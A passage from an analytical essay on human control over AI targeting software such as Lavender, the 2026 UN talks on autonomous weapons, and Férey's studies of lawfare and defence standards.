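*UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the United States largely prefers to let each state impose its own controls in line with international humanitarian law. Britain has also based past arguments on existing law. There is a good case for this approach, because distinction and proportionality bind whoever orders an attack, whatever the weapon. A commander who releases a drone that can't tell a soldier from a farmer is already breaking the law. A treaty written for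 current weapons might also be poorly suited to future ones.

Gaza is the obvious difficulty for the American view, since existing law applied there throughout. A defender of that view can answer that the problem was compliance, and that an army that ignores one treaty can ignore another. That seems right, but more specific rules would be harder to evade while claiming to obey them. Lawyers can disagree for years about whether civilian harm was "excessive", whereas an investigator can find out fairly quickly whether a reviewer saw the evidence. The speed problem is also a reason not to leave the matter to each state, because no state will want to slow down alone.

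### What meaningful control would require

The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urges states to preserve "meaningful human control". The UN experts' papers, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025), use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead. Neither phrase specifies what an officer at a screen has to do. In practice, he would need at least enough time to examine a case, the information to judge it, and the authority to refuse.

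Time is the easiest of these to write into a rule, but an officer could simply wait out a fixed minimum. A limit on how many targets one person may approve in a shift might work better, and would also help address the Promethean gap.

Information means the evidence itself. For a suspected militant, the reviewer would see the intercepted call, how old it is, and who else lives in the house. The program's reasoning stays hidden, but that matters less because the reviewer is judging the man rather than the program. This works well if the software noticed something a person can also recognise. If the score comes from hundreds of faint signals that mean nothing to a person, the reviewer has to investigate from the beginning and loses much of the time the software saved. This is probably the hardest part of the problem, because armies buy such programs to work faster than human analysts can, and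 real control would bring back some of the delay.

Authority to refuse is of little use without the other two. De Roucy-Rochegonde warns that the human in the loop may keep only "residual" control, in effect a bare veto. The officer must also be able to use that veto without being punished for it when his superiors want more targets. Records would help show whether he can. If a program is wrong about one name in ten, as Abraham's sources said of Lavender, and the reviewers reject one in a thousand, the review is missing most of the errors.

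Practice may also matter. De Roucy-Rochegonde cites research on "cognitive offloading", which means handing mental work such as navigation or calculation to machines. As people do this, their own skills weaken. Regular users of satellite navigation, for example, make less use of the part of the brain that handles spatial memory. Judging a target is very different from finding a street, but an army could reasonably make its analysts work some cases without the software.

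For some weapons, nobody can approve each shot. An air-defence gun has to fire too quickly for that, and a drone that has lost its radio link cannot receive approval. People then have to exercise control in advance, by limiting where the weapon may operate, for how long and against what. A drone that may attack only armoured vehicles, in one empty valley, for twenty minutes, could be under firmer human control than strikes on a list of names that an officer approves at a glance. If so, a human in the loop is not only insufficient for meaningful control but also not always necessary.

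These requirements would address most of Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde's concerns about speed and opacity, and would also make it easier to assign blame. De Roucy-Rochegonde follows the philosopher Robert Sparrow in thinking that autonomous systems create "responsibility gaps", cases where nobody can fully answer for the harm. Hinds replies, in effect, that the commander remains accountable whatever the machine did. The law can hold him accountable, but it is hard to blame a commander for something he could not have foreseen. A commander who had the time and evidence to assess the strike, and approved it anyway, has no such excuse, though no rule can guarantee that he would feel responsible.

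### The UN talks in late 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. They decide by consensus, so any state can block a result. The expert group created in 2016 adopted its latest report on 4 September 2026, according to its chair in a United Nations transcript (2026). The report sets out elements of an instrument but does not settle whether that instrument would be binding.

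In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Bot Mutiny reports that 50 states, including France and Germany, asked that month for a strict mandate to negotiate, with 25 days of talks in 2027. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a timetable for binding rules.

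The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States proposed five years of discussion about optional guidelines, according to NPR. The most detailed account of what followed is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* by Løvold (2026), who works for Lex International, a group that favours a treaty. A clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By the early hours of Saturday 21 November, the draft had shrunk to a promise to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions. An hour and a half later, the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

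States therefore have until 2028 to develop an instrument by consensus, which may or may not be binding. Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin in 2026. ABC News quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty. Her assessment is generous, because the majority gave up the binding mandate and Russia and the United States can still veto whatever comes next.

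Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to pursue rules elsewhere. They could write a stricter treaty that way, though probably without the powers that are building the weapons. Even a strict treaty might not cover the practice that troubles Férey most, in which a program proposes names and an army gives each one a 20-second check. The experts' provisional definition of an autonomous weapon excludes programs that only propose names.

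## Law and technical standards as instruments of power

A government that wants to keep its target-generating software can therefore support a treaty on autonomous weapons, as long as the treaty keeps that definition. Férey has studied such manoeuvres as "lawfare", which *Vers une guerre des normes ?* (Férey, 2022) defines as the use of law to establish, maintain or overturn a balance of power in order to constrain an adversary.

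### Four forms of lawfare

A state can reinterpret an existing rule. China claims the whole of the South China Sea on historical grounds, although the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea ties a country's maritime rights to its coastline. In July 2016 a tribunal in The Hague ruled for the Philippines against China. China rejected the ruling, and since 2021 Chinese law has allowed the coastguard to enforce China's interpretation by using force against foreign ships in waters China considers under its jurisdiction.

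A state can issue new rules where few exist. The United States adopted seven space policy directives between 2017 and 2020, which China criticised as an attempt to turn national policy into customary law. China and Russia proposed a treaty against an arms race in space, but it would not have stopped them from firing missiles at satellites. The United States rejected the proposal in 2008 and 2014, calling it a bad-faith attempt to buy time while its rivals caught up. A proposal on military AI from a country that lags behind in the technology is likely to meet the same suspicion.

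Courts can also serve as instruments of power. The Palestinian Authority spent years gaining recognition as a state so that it could join the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for war crimes, and it joined in 2015. In March 2021 the prosecutor opened an investigation that covered the 2014 Gaza war, Israel's use of force against protesters in Gaza in 2018, and the settlements in the West Bank.

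Finally, even an unproven accusation of illegality can damage an army's reputation. Férey's example is a French air strike near Bounti, Mali, in January 2021. The army's later public statements seemed to suggest that it had identified its targets by sex and age. Férey says that this was not French practice, but the wording invited comparison with American signature strikes. It is an odd example of lawfare, because the confusion she describes came from the army's own communications, not an adversary. She also leaves aside the more important question of whom the strike killed.

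### Dunlap's definition and Férey's

The current meaning of "lawfare" comes from Charles Dunlap, a US Air Force lawyer. Writing after NATO's air war over Kosovo and weeks after the attacks of 11 September, Dunlap (2001), in *Law and Military Interventions*, described it as a method of warfare that uses law "as a means of realizing a military objective". He accepted that lawfare sometimes reduces suffering. But he worried mainly that enemies who could not defeat the United States in battle were hijacking the rule of law to persuade the American public that their country was fighting illegally, for example by hiding weapons among civilians and publicising the deaths when American aircraft bombed the weapons.

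Dunlap (2009), in *Lawfare*, preferred a later definition, the strategy of "using—or misusing" law as a substitute for traditional military means. Férey quotes this wording as if it dated from 2001. Dunlap also gave more attention to the benefits of lawfare. Early in the war in Afghanistan, for example, the United States used a contract to keep commercial satellite images out of enemy hands.

Férey's definition requires neither a war nor a military objective, so it also covers sanctions and commercial lawsuits. It applies equally to the United States and its enemies. She describes how American judges have greatly extended the reach of American law since 1998, so that a payment in dollars or an email that passed through an American server can be enough to prosecute a foreign company.

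This even-handedness matters because people often use "lawfare" as an accusation. In a March 2021 paper for IRSEM, Férey complained that the label served to discredit the Palestinian Authority's campaign at the ICC. A year later she herself counted the campaign as lawfare, along with Israel's response to it.

### Israel's military lawyers and its "legal shield"

Israel is the study's main example of lawfare in military affairs. Since the Second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, the army has gradually come to see international law as part of the national interest rather than an outside constraint. Its legal department has the task of exploiting the law's "grey zones" to preserve the army's freedom of action. Ahaz Ben Ari, a former head of the department's international branch, told a conference in 2007 that the lawyers' job was to let the army operate. The branch grew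 from 20 members in 2009 to 30 in 2019, with another 30 officers in reserve.

A change of legal category can permit a great deal, as an example from an interview in Cabinet shows. At the start of the uprising, Daniel Reisner, another former head of the branch, argued that Israel was now at war with the Palestinians. A state at war may use deadly force in ways that a state at peace may not. The Supreme Court's 2006 ruling on targeted killing accepted that the laws of war applied.

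Dunlap views the same lawyers more favourably and praises Israel's preparations for the Gaza operation of 2008–09, when lawyers reviewed the plans and the army warned civilians by leaflet and telephone. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a lawyer who reviews a plan can block an unlawful strike or find a reading of the law that permits it. Férey recognises this when she says the advisers have to satisfy the army and keep their credibility with the public. The legal sign-off that officers described to the Guardian suggests that the lawyers were a real restraint before 7 October.

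Férey says the inquiry committees set up after a strike work as a "legal shield" for the army. Under the principle of complementarity, the ICC steps in only where the state concerned has failed to act. If Israel can show that it has investigated an alleged war crime itself, it can argue that the case should stay out of foreign courts. The committees often include former soldiers, who know the terrain but tend to sympathise with the people they are investigating, and no court can later use the testimony they collect.

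The Shehadeh case shows how law can serve as a shield. The families of people killed in the 2002 strike took the case to a Spanish judge. Israel regained control of the case by invoking the principle that nobody should be tried twice for the same act. According to Férey's paper for IRSEM, an Israeli committee then found the strike disproportionate, but nobody was prosecuted and the families received no compensation.

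National proceedings offer less protection from the ICC than Férey suggests. The court's statute lets it act when a state is unwilling or unable to investigate genuinely, but she writes as if any national proceedings were enough to stop it. In November 2024 the court issued arrest warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, and his former defence minister, over the war in Gaza. Committees that examine single strikes do little to protect leaders accused over the conduct of a whole war.

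Lawfare can also save lives. In 2010 Israeli forces boarded a flotilla bound for Gaza, and nine people died. When 14 ships prepared to try again in 2011, Shurat HaDin, a private Israeli legal group, wrote to their insurers and to Inmarsat, which provided their satellite communications, and sued when Inmarsat did not reply. Inmarsat withdrew its service. The group told the Greek government that the ships had neither insurance nor communications, and the Greek authorities kept them in port. Israel maintained its blockade without bloodshed, and no court had to decide whether the blockade was lawful.

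### The advice to France

Férey thinks France has been slow to take lawfare seriously and recommends work in three areas. The first is preparation. She says the armed forces should include legal attacks in their exercises, and the defence ministry should work more closely with the ministries of justice, finance and foreign affairs. She also wants military lawyers to propose ideas instead of only checking other people's.

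In legal intelligence, officials watch other states' laws and legal arguments for signs of what they are planning. Before invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia recognised two breakaway regions as independent states, which gave it a pretext for "defending" them. Férey says an observer could have used this legal groundwork to guess that an attack was imminent.

She also wants France to have a set of legal tools. It could adopt NATO's matrix for identifying hostile legal operations, which covers the adversary's intention to harm, the legal instrument it is using and the likely impact. France could also prepare counter-arguments, explain its own reading of the law during operations, and agree common positions with its allies. On the offensive side, it could take enemies to court and use French officials in international organisations to shape new rules.

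The matrix has no criterion for whether an accusation is true. A well-founded complaint about a French strike could score highly on all three criteria if it came from Moscow. Férey says that France should rebut accusations when the facts do not support them, but an army also needs a way to recognise accusations that are true, so that it does not treat evidence of its own mistakes as an enemy operation.

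### Standards and the "Brussels effect"

The 2022 study mentions AI only once, in noting that the United States has influence in the technical bodies that regulate the technology. It also mentions that states must review the legality of new weapons under Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, but does not discuss what such a review would involve for a weapon that uses AI.

After her 2023 book, *Les mots, armes d'une nouvelle guerre ?*, Férey returned to norms in *Sous le feu des normes*, a study of European defence. Férey (2025) distinguishes binding norms, such as laws and EU regulations, from voluntary ones, which are mostly technical standards. Less than 2 per cent of the norms that apply in France are binding. A company that ignores a voluntary standard faces no legal penalty but may lose customers. A voluntary standard can become binding, for example when the state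 writes it into a contract for a new weapon.

Many French officers and arms makers complain of too many norms, and Férey partly agrees. The French highway code requires fluorescent stickers on heavy vehicles, with no specific exemption for army vehicles that need camouflage. Civil aviation rules made drone training so difficult for army units that the prime minister's office had to broker an agreement.

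Férey wants France to keep the norms that make equipment safe and compatible, drop the superfluous ones, and help write the next ones. Ukraine made rapid progress with drones by ignoring norms, but this led to repeated explosive accidents that injured its own soldiers, and it later brought some of the norms back. NATO has a standard for 155 mm artillery shells, but 14 members chose to depart from it, which caused serious logistical problems when they all began sending shells to Ukraine.

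Férey's model of a norm that gives a state power is ITAR, the American arms export regulation. If a French missile contains a single American component that ITAR covers, France needs a licence from Washington to sell the missile abroad. French defence companies apply for about a thousand of these licences a year. Férey wants the EU to have a similar mechanism and to use the "Brussels effect", which the legal scholar Anu Bradford described in 2012. Foreign companies want access to the European market and find it simpler to make one version of a product, so they often follow European rules everywhere.

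Férey admits that this works less well for weapons. The EU has no single defence market, and the United States accounts for about 40 per cent of world military spending. She puts the EU's share at nearly 20 per cent, but the €326 billion she cites is about 14 per cent of her world total of $2,443 billion. Governments also order weapons to their own specifications, so an American manufacturer could build to a European standard for European buyers and ignore it for everyone else.

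Férey suggests that AI would be a good field for a "muscular" European policy on defence norms. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems into four levels of risk but exempts those sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A program that also has civilian uses can still fall under the Act. Férey proposes that member states agree a common position on military AI, perhaps drawing on the work of the French defence ministry's ethics committee, but she does not propose ending the exemption. The priority would be to establish a reliable performance rate for weapons that use AI and to ensure they are robust in all circumstances.

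Her reasons are European influence and a stronger arms industry. She says nothing here about banning any weapon or about what a human operator must do. A year earlier, by contrast, she and de Roucy-Rochegonde had called for urgent regulation.

A performance rate would still be useful. If Israel had been required to measure and publish one for Lavender, the public would not have to rely on anonymous officers for the 10 per cent figure. But a rate measured in a test may not hold in a war, where displaced civilians start to behave like suspects. A good rate could also make automation bias worse by giving officers another reason not to check. A rate for the software also does not limit how many civilians a commander may kill along with each target.

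### Whether strategic law can still bind

If law is a weapon, it is hard to see why a state should obey it when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. A treaty on autonomous weapons would then restrain only the states that had failed to find a loophole. European states have agreed to admit foreign observers to military exercises above 13,000 troops. Férey describes how Russia avoided this by reporting 12,700 troops and splitting larger exercises into smaller ones. An army could similarly evade a rule that sets a minimum time for reviewing targets. Férey also observes that lawsuits work mainly against liberal democracies, whose courts are independent, so law may have the least effect on the states that most need restraining.

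Férey replies that using norms strategically does not necessarily undermine their authority. States have always made international law by bargaining over their interests, and it has constrained them anyway. She accepts that liberal democracies face a dilemma, because they want to embody the rule of law while their rivals exploit it. She calls for a democratic debate about how to reconcile values with interests.

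The first part of this reply is persuasive. A rule can bind a state that accepted it for selfish reasons, just as a contract binds a company that signed it for profit. Even Russia made sure to stay under the threshold on paper, which it would not have done if the rule had meant nothing.

The appeal to values and interests is weaker, because Férey doesn't say what France should do when they conflict. She ends by recommending that France treat norms as a tool to preserve or even increase its "freedom of action". She had used the same phrase for what Israel's lawyers seek in the grey zones. A French government could follow her 2022 advice and end up with the "armed liberalism" she criticised in her 2020 book. France could guard against this by adopting only readings of the law that it would accept from an enemy.

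Some critics doubt that the concept of lawfare is worth keeping. *More blogfare on lawfare*, a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, points out that everyone uses the word differently and suggests that it may only describe political battles over law that have always existed. This is a fair criticism of Férey's definition, which covers a coastguard law, a criminal investigation and a badly worded press statement. Calling all of them lawfare also makes it easier to dismiss a justified lawsuit as an attack. Her four categories would be almost as useful without the military metaphor.

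Dunlap's better defence of the metaphor is that soldiers who see law as a weapon will have a practical reason to obey it, whatever they think of its moral basis. He calls the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, in Iraq, the most serious American military setback since 2001, because the scandal strengthened the insurgency. A commander who understands this has a selfish reason to prevent abuse.

This reasoning depends on abuses becoming public. Abu Ghraib became a disaster once the world knew what had happened there. Dunlap noted in 2001 that computer estimates of civilian deaths might one day be used as evidence against a commander who ignored them. Target-generating software could create similar evidence by recording what it recommended and how long an officer spent on each name. But the army usually controls those records. If it expects them to stay secret, it has little self-interested reason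 to make the officer spend more than 20 seconds on each one.
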